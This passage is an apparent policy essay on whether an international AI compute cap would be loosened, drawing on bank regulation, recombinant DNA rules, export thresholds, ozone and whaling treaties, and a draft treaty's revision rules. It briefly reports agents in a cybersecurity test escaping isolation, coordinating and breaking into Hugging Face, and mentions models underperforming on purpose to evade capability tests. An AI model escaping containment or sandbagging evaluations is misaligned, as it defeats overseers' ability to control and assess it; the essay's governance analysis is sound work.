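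The failure led regulators to propose a large increase in capital requirements in July 2023. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and regulators withdrew it in March 2026. The replacement would cut requirements by about 5 percent, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026, *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利*). Regulators had already relaxed a separate capital rule for the largest banks in November 2025. In September 2026 the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress-test results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final vote on the capital plan is due on 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

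This happened within four years of a failure that cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion. The memory of an accident may therefore protect a limit for only a few years, at least when the industry is well organised and the cause of the accident is open to argument.

The Fed also plans to adjust its dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). That is reasonable in principle, because a fixed dollar threshold becomes stricter as the economy grows and more banks cross it. To keep a compute cap equally strict, however, regulators would have to lower it regularly, because better training methods make a fixed number of FLOP more permissive. AI companies would be unlikely to ask for such reductions.

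### Recombinant DNA research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. They usually put the genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause some of these experiments, because bacteria carrying genes for toxins or from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required others to be done at one of four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. Many experiments also had to use weakened bacteria.

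Biologists soon pressed for looser rules, pointing out that no one had fallen ill and that some foreign competitors faced fewer restrictions. The absence of illness was weak evidence that looser rules would be safe, since the guidelines banned the most worrying experiments. But researchers also had direct evidence. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign genes could not turn the laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, into an epidemic germ. The strain survives poorly in the human gut and lacks many of the traits that let other strains cause disease.

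Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tried one of the feared experiments in a sealed laboratory. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected, although a tiny dose of the virus itself would have infected them. Critics replied that some of the cloned DNA was still infectious when researchers injected it, and that one virus could not represent every possible gene.

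The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from January 1979 and had exempted most work with K-12 by the early 1980s. It kept strict containment for genes from the most dangerous organisms. In 1982 its advisory committee rejected a proposal by two prominent biologists to make the guidelines voluntary. The historian Susan Wright has argued that politics did more than science to produce the consensus, because the experts at Falmouth concentrated on epidemics and neglected the risk to laboratory workers. She is right that they were under pressure, since Congress was considering laws that biologists badly wanted to avoid. But in the decades of experiments since, nobody has traced an epidemic to genes cloned in these weakened bacteria, so the decision to relax looks correct.

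The NIH had good evidence for loosening its limit because researchers could carry out a forbidden experiment on a small scale, in a place built to contain the worst result. Governments reviewing a compute cap would need a similar test. Supporters of a cap doubt that one is possible, since the model they fear might outwit the people containing it. Tests of smaller models would be safer, but reviewers would learn less from them about the next, larger models than the NIH learned about bacteria from Rowe and Martin's mice.

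### Export thresholds for computers

The United States has long restricted exports of powerful computers, which can help other countries design nuclear weapons or break codes. In the 1990s officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and manufacturers needed a licence to export anything above a threshold. Like a compute cap, the threshold used a number officials could calculate in advance as a stand-in for dangerous uses they could not observe.

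The US government raised its export threshold for computers sold to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002, a 27-fold increase in six years. Manufacturers lobbied for each increase, arguing with good reason that ordinary processors were improving so fast that a threshold meant for supercomputers would soon cover office machines. In 1999 Apple ran an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4, and boasted that the government classed the desktop computer as a weapon. Buyers could also get around the threshold by linking many cheap computers into a cluster.

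In 1995 Seymour Goodman and two colleagues, in a study for the US government, set out when such a threshold makes sense. It has to be above the power of computers that foreign buyers can easily get elsewhere, or it will be unenforceable, and below the power needed for important military work, or it will protect nothing. As hardware improves, the first level rises towards the second, and once they meet, no useful threshold is left.

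Visible misuse slowed the increases for a while. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. Congress responded by requiring companies to give notice of many smaller sales and delaying any new threshold for 180 days while members reviewed it. By 2000, hardware was overtaking thresholds before they took effect, so Congress cut the delay to 60 days.

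In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, criticised the increase to 190,000 MTOPS because computers that powerful were not yet widely available and the government had not properly studied what other countries' armed forces could do with them. Technical change was a sound reason for raising the threshold, but it also made it easy for officials to justify an increase without properly assessing the danger.

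Cheaper chips would put a compute cap under similar pressure. If thousands of companies could afford a run at the limit, inspectors would struggle to monitor them all, and companies would argue that a limit so easy to break should go up. But export controls are meant to preserve an advantage over other countries, so they lose their purpose once everyone can buy the same machine. A model that could cause a catastrophe would be just as dangerous if more people could afford to train it. Falling prices would therefore be a reason to improve enforcement or lower the cap, even though they led export controllers to loosen their limits.

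### The Montreal Protocol

Governments tightened the limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed richer countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by 1998.

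Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase these CFCs out completely by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they set an earlier deadline of 1996. Later meetings added other chemicals and set earlier deadlines for some of the substitutes. In 2016, governments meeting in Kigali added hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm ozone but do warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty.

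The argument that successful limits get raised too early predicts the opposite of this record, but its first two premises did not apply here. The treaty's success was not invisible, because the damage continued for years after governments acted. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone hole came back every spring and was still reaching record sizes in 2000 and 2006. Scientists could measure both the hole and the chemicals in the air, and could use models to estimate how much more ozone would have been lost without the treaty. At each meeting, governments therefore faced a visible harm with a well-understood cause.

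The costs also turned out to be low. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years, but CFCs were a small part of its business and it was developing replacements. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss, it promised to stop making them. Companies that had invested in replacements stood to gain from a ban on CFCs, so part of the industry now had a reason to support stricter limits. In 1990, governments set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

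The treaty's procedure made limits easier to tighten. Governments that had already accepted limits on a chemical could agree to cut it faster, and the new schedule bound every member without another ratification. If they could not reach consensus, the treaty allowed a two-thirds vote, so no single government could block a faster schedule. They always reached consensus, and the possibility of a vote may have helped.

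The protocol was less effective where users lacked a cheap substitute. Farmers used methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005. Governments could request exemptions for critical uses. The United States obtained one for that year equal to more than a third of its former consumption, largely to protect growers of crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Winding down the exemptions took about another decade. American officials did not need to dispute the danger to the ozone layer or renegotiate the limit, because the exemption gave growers what they wanted.

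AI developers would have no equivalent of DuPont's replacements unless researchers found a way to build similarly useful models that were clearly safe. A company that owned that method might campaign for a lower cap on everyone else. Without such a method, a cap would more often resemble the ban on methyl bromide.

### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission, an intergovernmental body set up in 1946 to manage whale hunting, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. Its catch limits had failed for decades, and scientists did not know enough about many populations to set safe ones. The change needed three quarters of the votes cast and passed with one vote to spare, 25 to 7, with five abstentions.

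The commission said it would reconsider the ban, and promised to assess whale stocks and look at other catch limits by 1990. Its scientists developed a cautious method of calculating catch limits and tested it in computer simulations of a hundred years of whaling with faulty data. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the method, and the chair of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method the following year but has never used it, because members could not agree on how to inspect whaling ships. Many members' real objection, though, was to whaling itself, which they had come to think was wrong however many whales there were.

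Meanwhile, some whale populations recovered strongly. Humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had fallen to a few hundred by the 1950s and now number about 25,000. The moratorium explains only part of this recovery, since the commission had already banned hunting humpbacks there in 1963. Antarctic blue whales remain rare. But the ban still covers some stocks for which the scientific uncertainty that justified it has largely gone.

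The three-quarters rule explains much of this. It almost prevented the moratorium in 1982 and has protected it since. In 2006 whaling countries and their allies won a vote, by 33 to 32, on a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, but a simple majority could not lift it. In 2018 Japan proposed a way to resume commercial whaling and lost by 41 votes to 27. Most members also had little money at stake, because petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil long before and few people still ate whale meat. The remaining whalers had much less to offer governments than banks or computer makers did.

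The whaling countries found ways out of the ban instead. Norway had formally objected to it, which exempted Norway under the commission's rules, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan hunted for decades under an exemption for scientific research, then left in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The ban still worked fairly well, since a few countries taking hundreds of whales a year do much less damage than the fleets of the 1960s. A compute cap would be far more vulnerable to such exits, because a single country could endanger everyone by training a dangerous model.

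### What decided each case

The table sorts the six limits by the pressures that seem to have mattered most.

| Limit | What happened | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| US 55 mph limit | Relaxed in 1987, repealed in 1995 | Cost in time, widespread disobedience, truckers and western states |
| Rules for mid-sized US banks | Eased in 2018 and 2019 | Quiet years after the crisis, lobbying by banks |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Relaxed from 1979 | Experiments that showed a lower risk, pressure from biologists |
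| US computer export thresholds | Raised repeatedly | Faster ordinary hardware, lobbying by manufacturers |
| Montreal Protocol | Tightened repeatedly | Continuing visible damage, cheap substitutes, easy procedure for tightening |
| Whaling moratorium | Kept despite some recovery | Three-quarters voting rule, weak market, moral objections |

Invisible success probably mattered most in the case of the banks. Congress eased their rules after a few years in which hardly any had failed, and no one could say how many the rules had saved. Lawmakers still believed that banks could fail, but they thought that banks of this size could not endanger the whole system. When one later did, the government had to protect all of its depositors.

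The speed limit is a more discouraging example for supporters of a cap, because Congress knew roughly how many lives it saved and relaxed it anyway. Governments might likewise raise a compute cap that burdened organised groups, even if they could somehow show that it had prevented harm. But voters have long accepted a few thousand road deaths a year in exchange for faster travel. Few people would knowingly accept a catastrophe for a similar benefit, so good evidence of the danger from AI might do more to keep a cap in place.

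Lobbying alone does not show that a change was premature. Biologists and computer makers both wanted looser limits for their own benefit, but each had evidence that a careful official would have partly accepted. The genetic engineering decision differed because someone had tested the danger itself. In the computer case, officials mostly checked how common the machines had become. In the banking case, supporters and opponents were still arguing about the danger three years after it arrived.

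Voting rules protected the whaling moratorium well, but they applied regardless of the evidence. Making a compute cap equally hard to raise would stop governments from loosening it after a few reassuring years. But a similar rule would have kept the 1976 restrictions on genetic engineering in force after Rowe and Martin had finished their experiment.

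## How an AI compute cap would come under pressure

A compute cap could loosen without a vote to raise it, just as Norway and Iceland resumed commercial whaling while the moratorium stayed in force. Besides raising the cap, governments could exempt certain kinds of training, count operations more leniently, leave the cap unchanged while training methods improve, or let the agreement lapse. A higher cap or a withdrawal would make headlines, but the other changes might go almost unnoticed.

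### A higher number, exemptions and counting rules

An increase in the cap would be hard to undo, for reasons Peter Barnett of MIRI gives in *The Closing Window* (2026). A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. If governments raised the cap for one year and somebody trained a dangerous model, restoring the old cap would not get rid of the model.

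Exemptions would attract less attention than raising the cap. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body exempt activities that he or she considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, unless the United States or China objected. Some exempt runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. That is sensible for a model that only analyzes X-rays, but a company could also describe a general model as medical technology because it was trained on medical literature, and officials would have to judge the model's abilities before it was trained. Applicants would probably come one at a time with sympathetic cases, as strawberry growers did when they wanted to keep using methyl bromide.

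Scher and colleagues also list safety evaluations among the possible exemptions. Researchers might want to train a larger model to find out whether larger models are dangerous, but the cap exists to prevent that experiment.

The rules for counting FLOP are even more obscure. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues would count either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Suppose a developer performs 1.8 × 10^24 operations in 8 bits, and each counts as half a 16-bit operation. The 16-bit equivalent is 0.9 × 10^24, which is under the cap, but the total is 1.8 × 10^24, which is over it. If a committee decided to count only the 16-bit equivalent, developers working in 8 bits could do twice as much training, and few people outside the industry would understand the change.

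The technical body would also keep a list of approved training techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Adding one efficient technique to the list would let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

Other kinds of limit would depend even more on definitions. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making its models more capable. They roughly estimate that a limit of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. In their illustration a company spends 64 percent of its compute on such work, so the limit would give it a strong incentive to relabel experiments as safety research. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give and that many cases are borderline.

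### Keeping the number while methods improve

The effective cap, the level of capability that a compute cap allows, rises as training methods improve. MIRI cites a 2024 study, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, for the speed of this rise. The study found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold fall each year.

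At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve after one year what took 3 × 10^24 at the start, and after two years what took 9 × 10^24. To hold capability constant over those two years, governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If they left the cap unchanged, it would by then allow models more capable than DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, even though it was deliberately set below the compute used for either.

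Newer estimates are mostly higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fits a trend line to the models that set new lows for the compute used to reach that level. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. The paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6.

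| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | What a 10^24 cap allows after two years, in FLOP at the starting methods | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

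If the tenfold estimate is right, governments would have to cut the cap to the draft treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP within two years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could do that much computation in about a week. Lowering the cap would eventually stop working, because inspectors could not watch every small cluster.

The higher estimates may overstate what would happen under a cap, because they measure how quickly developers match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated, often by training on a larger model's outputs. Nobody has reached the danger point, so developers would have no larger model to copy from.

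Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that a modern design needed 6.3 times less compute than an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from using more compute, and a cap would slow it. But the experiments were small, and the researchers extrapolated their results across five powers of ten. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

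Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into better algorithms to slow the erosion. They think inspectors could check compliance partly through interviews, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If the restrictions made each improvement take twice as long, then under the threefold estimate a cap of 10^24 would allow after two years what 3 × 10^24 allowed at the start, instead of 9 × 10^24. But a single discovery could undo this slowdown. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself. Peter Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would achieve far less once AI models could do the research.

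A fixed compute cap becomes looser as algorithms become more efficient, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute. Companies that wait for this don't have to persuade governments to raise the cap or defend the request in public. To keep the same level of safety, officials would have to propose a cut every year or so, and each cut would forbid training that had been legal the year before. They would also have to justify the size of each cut, although *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of ten. After several quiet years, a cut would look like a new burden imposed for no reason.

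Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body lower the cap immediately if delay created a security risk. But the change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could restore the looser limit by withholding approval.

### Lapse and withdrawal

Governments might also abandon a cap even if they still believe AI is dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have agreed to pause AI development. Each worries that the other will resume in secret, and the agreement lasts only while each would have time to respond if the other cheated. Chip factories keep working during the pause, so each month a cheating country could use more computing power and would need less time to reach a decisive lead. The countries can compensate by monitoring each other more closely, but eventually this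 costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

In Gan's example, a country that starts six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a rival that has stopped. After two years of growth in computing power, it needs less than six months. The two countries would willingly keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubled, they would never sign. These figures depend on assumptions about how each government values safety and power, so the direction of the effects matters more than the exact durations. Under Gan's assumptions, the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed between the United States and China would need cheaper monitoring or other help to last.

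A contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs, who writes as antra, is more pessimistic. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), antra argues that somebody would defect from any regulation of new model training within three or four years. But antra also thinks politics would make it virtually impossible to end a pause officially. The rule could then survive on paper while developers evaded it, as in Matthew Barnett's forecast.

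### Who would push for a looser cap

The sides in a dispute over a compute cap might resemble those in the 2026 argument over slowing AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Donald Trump rejected the idea the next day, as Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that some regulation was needed but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." He also said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins."

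Trump dismissed the danger from AI before any cap existed. If leaders who shared his view later inherited a cap, every year without a catastrophe would seem to prove them right.

*The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese President Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese-led network for open-source AI that same weekend, at a summit in New Delhi. Rivalry would put pressure on a cap even if both governments obeyed it, since each could suspect the other of preparing to leave.

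Rivalry with China may be a weaker argument against slowing down than Trump suggests. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. In Gan's example, 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader in this way. But Gan took the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario, so his result is not independent support. He also finds that some American rules could raise the worldwide risk by letting a less careful rival catch up when AI was already very powerful.

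*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump's allies have called the companies' warnings overblown or self-serving. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would let the government block risky training (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

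The charge would have some force against a cap like MIRI's. Companies could keep selling models they had trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, while a new competitor could not train one. This would give small developers a fair complaint and a reason to demand a higher cap. But the same advantage might lead some established companies to defend the cap, as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs once it had substitutes to sell. They would probably defend it only if they expected to earn more from their old models than from better ones.

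Investors could be the most determined opponents of a cap. Peter Barnett notes that companies are building data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and he expects the most obvious downsides of restraint to grow as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI. Yet Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, when it announced that it was delaying its next model. Anthropic could end that delay whenever it liked, so the rise is only weak evidence of how investors would treat a cap lasting decades.

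Some support for slowing down comes from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Their knowledge of the technology makes their concern harder to dismiss as ignorance, but their employers could afford much more lobbying.

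In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults said development was too fast and 8 percent said it was too slow. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast. If these opinions lasted, a politician who proposed a higher cap would be taking a risk.

However, people gave these answers while AI was advancing quickly, and a successful cap would slow it. Many Americans also object to data centres because of the water, farmland and electricity they use. If a cap reduced construction, it would have a visible benefit, which the argument that it would be raised too early leaves out. But it would do less for these voters if companies kept building data centres to run existing models, and some voters might lose interest in the cap once construction near them had stopped. Healy and Malhotra's results also suggest that voters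 can approve of a precaution without rewarding a politician for it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has already adopted and then removed a limit of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment.

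Anthropic (2026) presented the change as the result of more than two years' experience and promised more openness about its decisions. The new policy includes a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews. One executive was blunter, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that paused alone would have lost customers and influence while its rivals kept building the same dangerous models.

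The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought the company had broken a promise. Some concluded that such commitments were worthless, asking why anyone else should keep one if Anthropic could not.

A pause by Anthropic alone might have done little to reduce the danger, but the company knew it had competitors when it made the commitment in 2023. The commitment would have been most useful when it was hardest to keep, and Anthropic removed it as competition made a pause look like a bigger sacrifice.

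This looks closer to Gan's account of an agreement that fails because the other side is advancing. It does not fit the prevention paradox as well, because the company did not argue that years without a catastrophe showed the danger was small. An international cap would answer the executive's objection by binding every developer, but only if companies and governments believed the others were obeying it.

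Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. By then it was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates. The pause applies to release, whereas the commitment Anthropic loosened in February had also covered training. Anthropic could make both decisions without anyone else's approval.

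### Would AI incidents keep a cap in place?

A cap might not lead to the quiet years that the argument has assumed so far. Some of the models that MIRI's draft would leave in use have already caused trouble. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

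*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* describes the break-in as the event that ended researchers' optimism. Altman said it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", confirmed that OpenAI had paused training on the relevant models, and suggested that the industry might have to slow down. The employees' letter appeared the same month. The break-in killed nobody, but it seems to have affected people inside the industry a good deal. It did not persuade Trump, who dismissed the warnings two months later, and Garekar thought significant AI safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

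People also disagree about what such incidents mean. The same post quotes a commenter who compares these tests to shutting someone with a drinking problem in a liquor store and then calling them a violent drunk. The commenter argues that in ordinary use the models avoid situations in which they might do harm. If that is right, the break-in was mainly a warning about careless testing, though supporters of a cap would reply that someone will always be careless.

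Incidents under a cap would involve models that the cap allows, so they would be ambiguous evidence about larger models. Governments might conclude that the cap was too high and lower it. But opponents could argue that the world had accepted the cap's restrictions and still suffered incidents. They could also find the incidents reassuring, as people did with the near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied.

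Even an alarming incident may not hold attention for long. After Katrina, the share of people in New Orleans who named flood protection as a top concern roughly halved every five months. That is only a rough guide, but if concern about AI faded at the same speed and every incident added the same amount, an incident every five months would keep concern from ever falling below the amount that one incident adds. With one incident a year, concern would drop to about 23 percent of that amount before the next incident. With one every three years, it would fall below 1 percent.

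Frequent incidents could therefore remind people why a cap exists, as the ozone hole's return every spring did for the Montreal Protocol. But people can get used to repeated incidents that cause no serious harm, and each one would then add less concern than the last. Developers would also fix the faults that caused the incidents, so the permitted models would probably become safer. That would remove the reminders without showing that a larger model was safe.

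## Rules for revising a cap

The argument's fourth premise is that the procedures for revising a cap allow political pressure to influence the outcome. Treaty designers can prevent this by making the cap hard to change. But a rigid cap may also block safe increases and the reductions that governments need as training methods improve.

### MIRI's revision procedure

Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge of the agreement, initially made up of the United States and China. The Council would decide by consensus, and if its members could not agree, nothing would change. A technical body would handle the details, including proposals to change the cap, and either government could veto its decisions. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years and invite every member country.

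The drafters argue that the agreement would resist short-term pressure to relax its limits, because any relaxation needs consensus. This would help if only one government wanted a higher cap. For example, an American president who hoped for faster growth before an election would have to persuade Beijing. But it would help little if both governments felt the same pressure. That seems likely after several quiet years, when companies in both countries would be asking for more compute and neither government could point to a disaster as a reason to refuse. The drafters do not specify what evidence an increase would need, so the two governments could agree to one for any reason. They do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether, such as a years-long record of success in making AI systems act as people intend, but they leave the details open.

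It is unclear what happens if a government stays silent. The articles let the technical body modify the cap subject to a veto, while the drafters' commentary describes decisions by consensus. A determined opponent could block an increase under either rule. But if silence counts as consent, an increase could pass because the other government was distracted or had traded its silence for a favour.

An exemption stands unless one of the two governments objects. Each government could let the other's exemptions through in return for the same treatment, and more and more training would exceed the cap while it officially stayed at 10^24 FLOP. The drafters could prevent this by requiring the same approval for an exemption as for an increase in the cap, and by having inspectors publish how much compute exempt runs use each year.

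The veto that protects the cap from increases also makes it hard to lower. Suppose better methods make a cut necessary every year, and each government has an 80 percent chance of approving it, independently of the other. The chance that both approve would be 64 percent in a given year (0.8 × 0.8) and 26 percent for three years in a row. The government whose companies were gaining most from the new methods would have a reason to refuse. Each additional country that joined the Council would add another veto.

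The cap would probably not slow the search for better methods enough to make these cuts unnecessary. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of the improvements. But among those that took significant resources, the compute needed was doubling every year, so a cap might slow progress more in future.

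The head of the technical body could also use the thirty-day emergency power to raise the cap, because the drafters do not limit it to reductions. An official who feared that a country outside the treaty was about to build a dangerous model might raise the cap for a month so that members could keep up. Ten thousand H100s would need only about twelve days to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the model would still exist when the old cap returned. Allowing only emergency reductions, and keeping each one in force until both governments voted to end it, would be safer.

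### Schedules, expiry dates and supermajorities

A different default would make the veto favour caution. If the cap fell to a third of its previous level every year unless both governments voted to hold it, a government that blocked every decision would get a tighter cap instead of a looser one. The cap in the European Union's carbon market falls by a set amount each year unless lawmakers pass new legislation to stop it. In 2018 and 2023 they made the yearly cut steeper.

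The rate is hard to choose. If the cap were cut to a third each year, it would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, which is close to the draft's reporting threshold. Researchers would lose useful work for little gain in safety if methods improved less than threefold a year. If methods improved tenfold a year, the cap would in effect become looser every year despite the cuts.

Officials could tie the cap to measurements. Each year the technical body could train small models with the latest methods, compare them with older ones, and cut the cap in proportion to the compute saved. Lifland and colleagues recommend something similar for limits on how companies divide up their compute. They want the government to measure the ability of the best models, partly with private tests that companies cannot prepare for, and to adjust the limits accordingly. A company might make its models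 underperform on purpose, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI auditors review the company's research.

An expiry date has the opposite effect, because if a cap ends unless both governments renew it, either one can end it by refusing. The US Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in September 2004 because Congress had not renewed it. A study for the Justice Department that year concluded that renewing the ban would probably have small effects on gun violence, perhaps too small to measure reliably. One reason was that people could still use the many weapons and magazines made before the ban, much as they could keep using older AI models under MIRI's draft.

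The lapse may have been reasonable, and expiry dates force governments to reconsider measures that might be useless. But at each renewal, supporters of a compute cap would face the problem Ginsburg saw with preclearance. Expiry dates would be more useful for increases and exemptions than for the cap itself. Developers would have to reapply to keep training at the higher level, though the models they had already trained would remain.

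A larger council could require a supermajority, which is more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. Suppose twelve governments vote on increases. Each has a 90 percent chance of supporting a safe increase and, because of lobbying, a 60 percent chance of supporting an unsafe one. If they decide independently, the chances of approval are as follows.

| Votes needed out of twelve | Unsafe increase passes | Safe increase passes |
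|---|---|---|
| Seven (a simple majority) | 67% | Over 99% |
| Nine (three quarters) | 23% | 97% |
| Twelve (unanimity) | 0.2% | 28% |

The three-quarters rule stops most of the unsafe increases and few of the safe ones, while unanimity stops nearly all increases. These invented figures overstate the benefit of supermajorities because they assume that governments decide independently, but they would not. If the same years without an incident or the same lobbying persuaded them all, twelve votes would provide little more protection than one.

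Great powers may refuse to be outvoted on something as important as a compute cap, and a country that lost a vote could leave, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission. Scher and colleagues want few governments on the Council because a small group can change the rules quickly.

A treaty could also set different rules for lowering and raising the cap. The members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten a schedule by a two-thirds vote. An AI agreement might let either the United States or China lower the cap if the technical body agreed that methods had improved, while still requiring both to agree to raise it. This would solve the problem of the yearly cuts, but the country that was behind might use the rule to hold back the leader, so the technical body would need to be hard to influence.

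### Conditions agreed in advance

Governments could decide what would justify raising the cap before anyone asks them to raise it. Russell Alexander wanted something like this in 1976, when he asked what evidence would stop the swine flu vaccination programme.

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed "common limits" that AI companies would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text after its main training run and before any later training. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and the company's latest models are below 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim,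 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be.

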